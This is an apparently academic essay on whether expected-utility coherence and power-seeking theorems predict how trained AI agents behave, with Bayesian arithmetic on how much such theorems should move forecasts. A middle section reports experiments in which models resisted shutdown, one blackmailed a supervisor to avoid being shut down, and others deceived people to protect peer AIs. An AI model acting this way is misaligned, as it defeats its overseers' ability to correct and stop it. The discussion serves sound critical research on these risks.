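A system that maximizes a utility function should choose consistently, and it should also work harder for outcomes with higher utility if extra effort makes them more likely. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They first asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies, and fitted a utility function to its answers. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

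Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for an imaginary competition. It was told that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in one version of the instructions and low in the other. A panel of three AI judges compared the two entries without knowing the promised outcomes.

The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, not significantly different from half. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit. The models could write better when told how important it was to do well, which clearly improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations. Entries written with this instruction beat those without it 76.8% of the time.

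One possible explanation is that the models didn't believe in the sponsor, but they didn't ignore the stakes completely. When the prize was funding for a harmful cause, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no cause at stake. This could reflect safety training, which teaches models to avoid helping with harmful projects, rather than the preferences Zhou and Ackerman had measured.

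Accurate predictions of a model's held-out choices show that it isn't answering haphazardly, but they don't show that it is trying to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. This is a serious gap for forecasts about AI, because the coherence argument is supposed to predict what AI systems will do, not just how they will answer questionnaires.

### Testing the axioms one at a time

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between two investments, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The models had to answer with a single letter.

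The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. The models also nearly always rejected investments with a lower return and a higher risk than the alternative. This is evidence against Goldstein's forecast, because a one-letter answer is about as close to pure next-word prediction as a choice can get. But these choices were unusually easy to keep consistent, since only two numbers mattered.

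The models did worst on tests of whether irrelevant details affected them. How strongly a model favored an investment could depend on its place in the list and on whether a third, clearly worse investment was added. These changes rarely reversed a preference unless the two options were almost equally attractive. The experiment with nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles found that people are also sensitive to context.

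Buchanan and Foster's test of completeness only checks whether a model answers with one of the options on offer, so it doesn't cover the axiom that Thornley discussed. An agent like the museum's, which can't rank a painting against a manuscript, would pass if it named either one. None of the tests covers the independence axiom for lotteries, so a model could pass them all without maximizing expected utility.

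Researchers have trained an open model to have particular levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. Developers can therefore deliberately give a model a consistent preference, at least for simple investments. Coherence might become more common because customers want predictable agents, even if it doesn't arise automatically as models become more capable.

Newer models may behave differently. The most capable models Wang and colleagues tested were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest models because of the cost. If the trend in Wang and colleagues' data continues, the stronger models released since then should have fewer circular preferences, but comparing finished models can't show why. To test the coherence argument's explanation, researchers could train some agents among traders who exploit circular preferences and others among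 traders who don't, then check whether the first group becomes more coherent.

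## Do power-seeking theorems describe trained AI agents?

Even if AI systems come to pursue goals consistently, the expected utility theorem doesn't show which goals they will pursue. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that we can still predict part of their behavior, because some things help with almost any goal. A system trying to cure cancer and one trying to win at chess can both achieve more if they keep running and have more computers. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. Power-seeking theorems are attempts to prove a version of it, usually that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown and keep its options open.

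### Counting goals

Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or continue, which lets it choose among three others. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw the value of each outcome independently from the same distribution. Each of the four is equally likely to be the most valuable, so continuing is best three times in four. If continuing led to 99 outcomes, it would be best 99% of the time.

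The argument also works without probabilities. We can take any goal that favors shutting down and swap the value of shutdown with that of each other outcome in turn:

| Goal | Shutdown | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Shut down |
| Swap with A | 6 | 10 | 3 | 1 | Continue |
| Swap with B | 3 | 6 | 10 | 1 | Continue |
| Swap with C | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 | Continue |

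Every goal that favors shutting down has three variants like these that favor continuing. Two different goals never share a variant, because moving the highest value back to shutdown restores the original. So three times as many goals favor continuing as shutting down.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general version for agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. They define the power of a state as the reward an agent could get from that state onward, averaged over a range of possible goals. If values in the small example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, continuing gives the agent a power of 0.75 and shutdown gives it 0.5.

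Roughly, the theorem applies when the long-run outcomes available after one choice include a copy of those available after another. Among all the ways to reassign a goal's rewards to different states, at least as many make the first choice best as make the second best. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future will usually avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to avoid an approaching ghost, even though few resemble the game's real score.

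*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, gives an example in which the action that leads to more power is a detour and is best only a third of the time, so the result isn't true by definition.

The theorem assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy, which means it always acts in a way that earns the maximum possible reward. In the theorem, "most" refers to a count of reassigned goals. This count becomes a probability only if all the reassignments are equally likely, as they are when the values are drawn independently from one distribution. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't choose reward functions this way, because developers try to pick good ones. They also conjecture, without proving it, that optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

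### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real AI systems are rarely optimal, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the count doesn't depend on optimality. The agent only needs to be "retargetable," which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. In the small example, even an agent that always picks the *worst* outcome would continue three times in four. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that shuts down whatever its settings, because that agent isn't retargetable.

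Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training methods make agents more retargetable. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, DQN, an older learning algorithm, never leaves the first room, so no choice of rewards can direct it to anything outside. Algorithms that explore better can be directed to many more places, most of them outside that room. But this reasoning is still based on counting possible settings, which developers don't pick at random.

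An agent's eventual goal, if it has one, can also differ from the reward developers use to train it. Turner and Tadepalli note that rewards adjust a network during training without necessarily making reward its goal. Turner later said he had made a serious error in dismissing a colleague's objection that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study. He still thought the theorems could be informative about goals represented inside an agent. In his essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he worries about people instructing AI agents to carry out large-scale projects, but sees no good evidence that language models will become an existential threat without such instructions.

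Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to close the gap between power-seeking theorems and trained agents. They begin with an agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the end of a game level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Its training had been consistent with both getting the coin and reaching the end, and it had learned the unintended goal of reaching the end.

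Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. They put it in a situation from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. Its training rewards don't restrict the values of the states it can reach, so the swapping argument applies to them. If the agent can reach n states that it can keep revisiting, at least n/(n + 1) of the possible goals favor avoiding shutdown.

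Shutdown has a further disadvantage in their model because it gives its reward only once. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 10, another state gives 3 on every visit, and each step's reward counts 90% as much as the one before. Staying in the other state forever is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 30, so the agent stays there even though shutdown's reward is larger than the reward for any single visit.

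The equal-likelihood assumption is the weak point because, like the uniform average in the no-free-lunch theorems, it implies that what an agent has learned is irrelevant to anything new. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that if a model wouldn't steal a garden snake, it is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered an albino snake. The coin example partly supports this objection, because the wrong goal the agent learned was closely related to its training rather than drawn at random from all the goals it could have pursued.

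### How strong is the tendency?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random. He lets the agent care about everything that happens, including its own actions. Its desires are then equally likely to favor either of any two complete plans, but he finds three weaker biases.

The agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. This bias can be small. In one illustration, three options have 38%, 33% and 29% chances of being chosen.

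It also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them and be certain to take the first prize. There are three possible results, and two are available only if it keeps its desires, so it keeps them two times in three. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that rational agents need to preserve their goals at all.)

The third bias is toward choices that allow more choices later, which is close to what Turner and colleagues found. Gallow shows that this bias differs from self-preservation. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent with random desires will probably play, because playing allows more possible plans.

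Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely." People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Similarly, a bias toward plans that harm humanity wouldn't make such a plan probable. He also doesn't think the three biases clearly favor harmful plans.

### What the count leaves out

Thorstad shows in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the count is easy to reverse. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with ten harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting different flocks of sheep. In the small example, 10 out of 13 random goals would then favor going to count sheep. Either this gives us an easy way to make AI systems safe, or a sensible agent would see that the ten states are practically the same, and the number of states is a poor guide to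 what agents will do.

This is a strong objection to the count, since the prediction depends on how finely we divide up the outcomes. But it doesn't show that agents with realistic goals would accept shutdown. Someone who wants a house built has the same reason to keep the builder working, no matter how many ways there are to be idle.

Thorstad's other main objection is that avoiding shutdown is far from taking over the world. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A theorem about how useful power is can't show that an agent would pursue it no matter what else it had to sacrifice. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, although we need to know about the designers' choices.

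### Planning without random goals

Defenders of instrumental convergence can give up the counting argument and still keep much of their conclusion. An AI agent that is trying to build a factory over three years, and understands that shutdown would end the project, has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it is far from optimal and its goal is exactly the one its developers gave it. Joseph Carlsmith takes roughly this view in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He expects systems that plan strategically toward problematic objectives to have incentives to seek power by default, although he accepts that it might be easy to train them not to act on those incentives.

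Other defenders specify when the argument should apply. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Richard Ngo and colleagues, focuses on agents with broad goals that conflict with what people want. It argues that such agents would behave well as long as they expected supervisors to penalize misbehavior, which would make good behavior in tests less reassuring. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), instrumental convergence is more likely to predict what agents do if they have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

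In 2024 Elliott Thornley, who had criticized the coherence argument, proved a theorem about shutdown that doesn't require random goals. If an agent prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses its shutdown button, it will try to prevent the press. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent chooses by looking ahead and cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself.

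Thorstad replies that a request to shut down can change what an agent prefers. A dog that wants to eat something disgusting may still drop it when told to. The request may also be a sign that something has gone wrong. An agent that cares about people's wishes would therefore see a difference between obeying and interfering, which violates Thornley's condition. Whether AI systems resist shutdown then depends largely on how much weight they give to instructions, which researchers can test.

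### Models that kept working

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 leading models a series of math problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to keep answering problems after that. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95% of runs.

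Instructions made a large difference. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the resistance rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the models should comply even if shutdown interrupted their work reduced Grok 4's rate to 67%, and putting the shutdown instruction above all others reduced it to 2%.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in the same setting. The model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task, and it stopped resisting when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. Written reasoning can leave out part of what drives a model, but the effect of the instructions supports the same explanation. Thorstad reports that three leading models also stopped resisting when the researchers told them they would be wiped and replaced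 by a more capable system, which should have made them resist more if they had been trying to survive.

A researcher on the original experiment has also attributed the resistance largely to a drive to finish tasks. This makes sense because developers reward models for completing tasks, and the basic instructions didn't include a rule that shutdown mattered more than the math.

An unfinished task can't fully explain the results of other experiments. In a fictional scenario from 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. In related tests, models sometimes used blackmail when the only threat to them was being replaced, and explicit warnings didn't reliably stop them. But the scenario also resembles a thriller plot, and a model trained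 on a lot of fiction may have continued the story in a familiar way.

The OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) describes a study in which models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro deceived people to protect *other* AI systems from shutdown, without being told to. Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't predict this, because it concerns an agent's own options. The models may have expected the other systems to be useful, or may have imitated the loyalty people show each other in human writing.

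### Does the theorem explain this behavior?

The math experiment supports the defenders' reply better than it supports the argument from counting possible goals. The models had a goal that shutdown would interrupt, and the most capable ones usually avoided shutdown. Counting possible goals adds nothing to this explanation, because the researchers had assigned the goal. That argument also doesn't explain why one extra sentence nearly eliminated the resistance in two of the three models.

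This is only mildly reassuring. If a model will resist shutdown to finish some math problems, it might also do so for a long-term goal acquired in training, which could be harder to override with an instruction. To test this, researchers could train models to have different long-term goals, then check whether they resist shutdown when their instructions give them no reason to. Shutdown experiments also don't settle the conjecture about gathering resources. Testing that requires tasks where extra money or computing power would help but the agent has no permission to take it.

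Developers can also train agents to favor neither long runs nor short ones. Thorstad describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button delayed shutdown. The agents learned to choose almost evenly between short and long runs, and they collected nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had.

Thorstad objects that neutrality about run length makes agents less useful. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields two, an ordinary agent always takes the long run, while a neutral agent takes it half the time and averages 1.5 coins. The loss grows with the value of the extra time, so it would be largest on the long projects for which people most want capable agents.

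## How much should a theorem change a forecast about AI?

Researchers can test whether today's models resist shutdown, but nobody can yet observe AI systems far more capable than people. Anyone who uses a theorem to forecast how such systems will behave has to decide how much to trust it before its predictions can be checked. Economists and biologists have long argued about a similar problem, because their models also have premises known to be false.

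### Do false premises matter?

The economist Milton Friedman argued in a 1953 essay that false premises don't matter if a theory's predictions succeed. He suggested that we can predict where a tree's leaves will be densest by supposing that each leaf knows the relevant physics and moves to where it will get the most sunlight. Leaves can't do either, but the prediction is largely right. Friedman thought economists should likewise judge the premise that firms maximize profit by how well it predicts markets, not by asking managers how they set prices.

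He had a good argument for this. The simplest formula for falling objects is exact only in a vacuum. It works well for a ball that falls from a roof and badly for a feather, although the air pressure is about 15 pounds per square inch in both cases. Measuring the pressure therefore doesn't show whether the formula is accurate enough, so we have to drop the object and compare its fall with the prediction.

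Nobody can test a theorem's predictions on a superintelligent AI system. Friedman accepted that people sometimes have to judge a theory before they can test it, and that its success with related phenomena should then count in its favor. But he found it hard to say how much, because that depends on how closely related the phenomena are.

His critics replied that the premises are evidence too. Hausman (2007), in *The Philosophy of Economics*, compares a theory to a used car. A test drive is only a small sample of how the car will perform, so a mechanic's opinion of the engine is useful, especially if the buyer plans to drive in new conditions. Nobody would need to look under the hood if the test drive showed how the car would perform for the rest of its life.

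*Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) points out that people who build machine learning models face the same problem with unusual inputs. For example, the rules y = x and y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) both give 0, 1 and 2 when x is 0, 1 and 2, but when x is 10, the first gives 10 and the second 730. With data for only the first three values, we can't tell from past success which rule to trust, but we might if we knew what produced the data.

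In a reply to Friedman that Hausman reprints, Herbert Simon questioned whether the theory that firms maximize profits had succeeded in the past. He argued that nobody had observed whether firms charge profit-maximizing prices, because economists are no better than firms at working out what those prices are. Researchers had studied whether managers can do the calculation, and the evidence was that they can't. Simon proposed a different defense of false premises, which he called the continuity of approximation. It holds that if real conditions are close enough to a theory's premises, its conclusions will be approximately correct.

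But some theorems can give a completely wrong answer when a premise is only slightly false. Suppose several shops sell the same kettle, which costs them $20, to customers who would pay up to $50. If customers can compare prices for free, competition should push the price down to $20. But if checking another shop costs a customer $1 in bus fare, a shop can charge $20.90 without losing anyone who has already come in. The other shops can do the same, and then they can all go higher. Peter Diamond showed in 1971 that in a model like this the equilibrium price is the full $50, however small the cost of checking.

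### When different models agree

In 1966 Richard Levins argued that his fellow biologists should study a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If all the models lead to the same result, it probably doesn't depend on any one of their false premises. "Our truth," he wrote, "is the intersection of independent lies." Stephens's finding about foraging fits this idea, since the predictions that many models shared did better than those specific to one.

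Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 1993 that agreement between models isn't in itself evidence about the world. If we know at least one of the models is true, anything they all imply must be true. But usually we know they are all false, and they may agree because they share a mistake. For example, several of the power-seeking theorems involve counting possible goals. If that count is a poor guide to what training produces, several such theorems should change a forecast little more than one would.

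Levins replied that the models should share a realistic core. Varying everything else then shows whether the result follows from the core or from the simplifications. This is reasonable, but someone still has to check the core against observation. Levins's reply also implies that Thornley's shutdown theorem, which doesn't need random goals, adds more support than another theorem that counts random goals would.

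### Models as credible worlds

In "Credible Worlds," also in Hausman's collection, Robert Sugden asks how anyone can draw conclusions about the real world from a model. One of his examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregated cities. Schelling tells readers to scatter pennies and dimes over a board of 64 squares, leaving some empty. Readers then move each coin that has too few neighbors of its own kind (less than a third, say) to the nearest empty square where it would have enough. The board ends up sharply divided between pennies and dimes, even though the rule allows a coin to be in the minority among its neighbors. Sugden tried this on a computer with various thresholds and kept getting the same pattern.

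Sugden points out that if Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit are segregated, we expect Cleveland to be segregated too, because similar causes are probably at work. He argues that we can treat the checkerboard model of segregation as one more city, as long as it is credible, meaning that the real world could be like the model.

His other main example is George Akerlof's model of used cars, in which sellers know how good their cars are and buyers don't. Buyers value any given car 50% more than its owner does. At a price of $4,000, owners offer only the cars they value at less than $4,000. Those cars are worth $2,000 on average to their owners and $3,000 to buyers, so nobody pays $4,000. The same happens at every price, so nobody sells a car. People do sell used cars, so the model is useful only as an exaggerated picture of how bad cars tend to drive out good ones.

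Sugden's account is a fair description of how people learn from models, but it gives less support to theorems about superintelligent AI than to Schelling's model of segregation. Real cities are visibly segregated, and many people plausibly dislike being heavily outnumbered, so Schelling's model only has to connect a likely cause with a known effect. Nobody has observed a superintelligent AI, so theorems about one have no known effect to explain. We can also use our experience of cities to judge whether a model city is credible, while our sense of how a superintelligent machine would behave comes largely from fiction and from comparisons with people.

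### Has expected utility theory predicted anything?

In 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether expected utility theory is reliable enough to support forecasts about AI. Ngo asked for examples of facts that someone had used the theory to predict in advance.

Yudkowsky replied that there are few, because most of what the theory implies about people is already common sense. People want some things more than others, think some outcomes are more likely than others, and act on both. If a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they look for another. He thought these facts were still evidence, because minds could have worked differently. Similarly, evolutionary theory explains why animals want things connected with reproduction and don't, for example, want to roll down hills, and it would be a mistake to ignore this because it seems obvious.

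He also argued that we can't avoid relying on some theory, because we have only two major examples of general optimization, natural selection and humans. In his view, people who reject his theory for its lack of advance predictions will forecast AI with an unstated theory of their own. He accepted that his theory doesn't justify the certainty with which a physicist dismisses a perpetual motion machine.

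Ngo agreed that fitting known facts is some evidence for a theory. But he argued that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits the facts, and that advance predictions are the best protection against this. He also expected a deep theory to be useful in unexpected places, as probability theory has been. Nobody had used the theory to discover something new about either of the two known examples of general intelligence, and he found this more worrying because there were only two to study. In the comments he added that grand theories are often flexible enough to fit any outcome. For example, someone who sees advanced AI as the next stage of capitalism could count human extinction as confirmation that capitalism is destructive.

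Yudkowsky answered that Ngo was treating a piece of mathematics like a theory of physics. It would have been strange to ask Newton for proof that calculus is powerful, when the question was whether the planets move as his equations describe. This is a good point, but the assumption that advanced AI systems will resemble the agents in the theorem still needs evidence. Ngo's request for predictions is just as reasonable when applied to that assumption.

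### A forecast about bacteria

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, responded with a forecast that biologists could check. Bacteria sometimes need to turn substance A into B and at other times B into A. Wentworth predicted that they won't do both at once if converting back and forth wastes energy. More generally, we should be able to assign values to all the substances in a cell such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose products are worth less than its inputs.

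Suppose each conversion uses energy worth 1. If A is worth 3 and B is worth 5, the cell should turn A into B, because 3 + 1 is less than 5, and suppress the reverse reaction. No values could justify running both reactions, because B would have to be worth at least 1 more than A, and A at least 1 more than B. A cell that ran both would be like the shopping agent that paid to swap fruit in a circle.

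Wentworth used stored resources such as fat to extend the idea to expected utility. If fat is worth 1 in times of plenty and 10 in a famine, and the organism gives famine a weight of 20%, stored fat should be worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. The same weights should account for the value of everything else it stores.

Ngo welcomed this as a useful advance prediction. Wentworth hadn't seen any results that tested it, but biologists had already found that bacteria sometimes run energy-wasting cycles.

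Wentworth had added that if the forecast failed, the cell was probably using the energy for something useful that biologists hadn't yet understood. Adam Shimi objected that this made it sound as if no failure could count against the theory. Wentworth replied that this explanation was also a prediction, and that if biologists investigated a wasteful cycle and found nothing new, that would count heavily against expected utility theory.

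When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury strayed, but it didn't exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit. Wentworth's defense is therefore legitimate, as long as biologists decide beforehand what would count as a benefit and how hard to look for it. Otherwise they can always suppose that the benefit exists and they haven't found it yet.

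Even a complete success would have been limited evidence about AI. Forecasts that AI systems will seek power depend mainly on the systems pursuing goals. Wentworth himself distinguishes this from making consistent trade-offs, which a bacterium can do without planning anything.

### Calculating the change

Suppose a theorem shows that AI systems will avoid shutdown if certain premises hold. Our confidence that they will avoid it should be

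p·r + (1 − p)·q,

where p is the chance that the premises hold closely enough in real systems, r is the chance that the systems avoid shutdown if the premises hold, and q is the chance that they avoid it if the premises don't hold.

If we had no view about the effect of the premises before seeing the theorem, we might put the probability of its conclusion at 0.4 both for systems that meet the premises (r) and for systems that don't (q). The theorem raises r to 0.9, not 1, because the premises may hold only approximately and we may have misunderstood what the conclusion means in practice. It doesn't change q, because it has no bearing on systems that don't meet its premises. If the probability that a system meets the premises (p) is 0.3, a correct proof raises our forecast from 40% to 55% (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55).

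The change equals p times the increase in r, so it depends heavily on p:

| Chance that the premises hold | Forecast before the theorem | Forecast after it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 42.5% |
| 10% | 40% | 45% |
| 30% | 40% | 55% |
| 60% | 40% | 70% |
| 90% | 40% | 85% |

A theorem also matters little if it proves something we already expected. If we thought beforehand that systems meeting the premises would avoid shutdown 85% of the time, and the theorem raised that to 90%, the forecast would move by only 1.5 points when p is 0.3. An agent with an unfinished task has an obvious reason to keep running, so a proof of this should change few people's minds.

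p should account for the chance that something outside the theorem decides the outcome, and it is easy to set p too high by considering only the theorem's stated premises. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about AI systems that improve their own design. AI then became much more powerful by a less exotic route, as companies trained models with far more computing power. Yudkowsky described his mistake as closer to a correct argument about the wrong subject than to a wrong argument, and he still expected self-improvement to matter for more advanced systems. Ngo replied that such a forecast also assumes that nothing else will make the argument less relevant, and Yudkowsky agreed.

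### Small violations and new tests

How close is close enough depends on the theorem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the premises hold almost exactly, a 40% chance that they hold roughly, and a 50% chance that they fail badly. A fragile theorem helps only in the first case, while a robust one also helps in the second:

| Premises | Chance | Chance of the behavior, fragile theorem | Chance of the behavior, robust theorem |
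|---|---|---|---|
| Hold almost exactly | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Hold roughly | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Fail badly | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Overall forecast | | 45% | 61% |

The fragile theorem moves the forecast by 5 points and the robust one by 21. Showing that a known result still holds when its assumptions are slightly violated can therefore change a forecast more than the original proof did.

Tests on current models can change the estimated chance that a theorem's premises hold. Suppose that chance is 30%, and the predicted behavior has a 90% chance of appearing if the premises hold and a 40% chance if they don't. Seeing the behavior should then raise the chance that the premises hold to 49% (0.27 ÷ 0.55), and not seeing it should lower the chance to about 7% (0.03 ÷ 0.45). Results from current models should change a forecast about future models by less than this, because the premises might hold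 for one and not the other.

The same arithmetic helps to explain why Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about common-sense predictions. If r is 0.99 and q is 0.98, a successful prediction raises p only from 30% to 30.2%. Yudkowsky would say that q should be much lower, because minds could have been very different. That is true if the alternative to his theory is that minds behave at random, but q is almost as high as r if the alternative is that people repeat whatever has worked before, because such people would also look for ways around a regulation. If a theory's defenders would accept any result as consistent with it, there is no reason to set r above q, so no result should change p.

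### Which theorems get proved

Forecasters don't see a random sample of possible theorems, because researchers have more reason to prove, publish and cite striking results than dull ones. Suppose there are 100 simplified models of AI, all equally realistic. In 30 the agent avoids shutdown, in 30 it accepts shutdown, and in 40 its behavior depends on details. If researchers publish only the first 30, a forecaster will see only theorems in which the agent avoids shutdown, although the full set of models favors neither outcome.

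Those proofs may all be correct, but we should set p lower if researchers chose the premises to get the result than if they chose them for their realism. Lowering p from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the forecast from 55% to 45%. This selection also weakens Levins's argument, because agreement between models is less impressive if researchers discarded the ones that disagreed. In their work on the simplex method, Bach and colleagues reduced the problem by studying real software before choosing their main assumptions.

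Theorems with opposite conclusions may both be available, as with the coherence argument and Goldstein's proof that language models will stay exploitable. Suppose one theorem makes a behavior 90% likely if its premises hold, and another makes it 10% likely if a different, incompatible set of premises holds. If each set has a 30% chance of holding, and the behavior is 40% likely when neither does, the forecast is

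0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.46.

Someone who knew only the first theorem would have forecast 55%. If experiments then showed that the first set of premises had a 50% chance of holding and the second set only a 10% chance, the forecast would rise to 62% even if no one had proved a new theorem.
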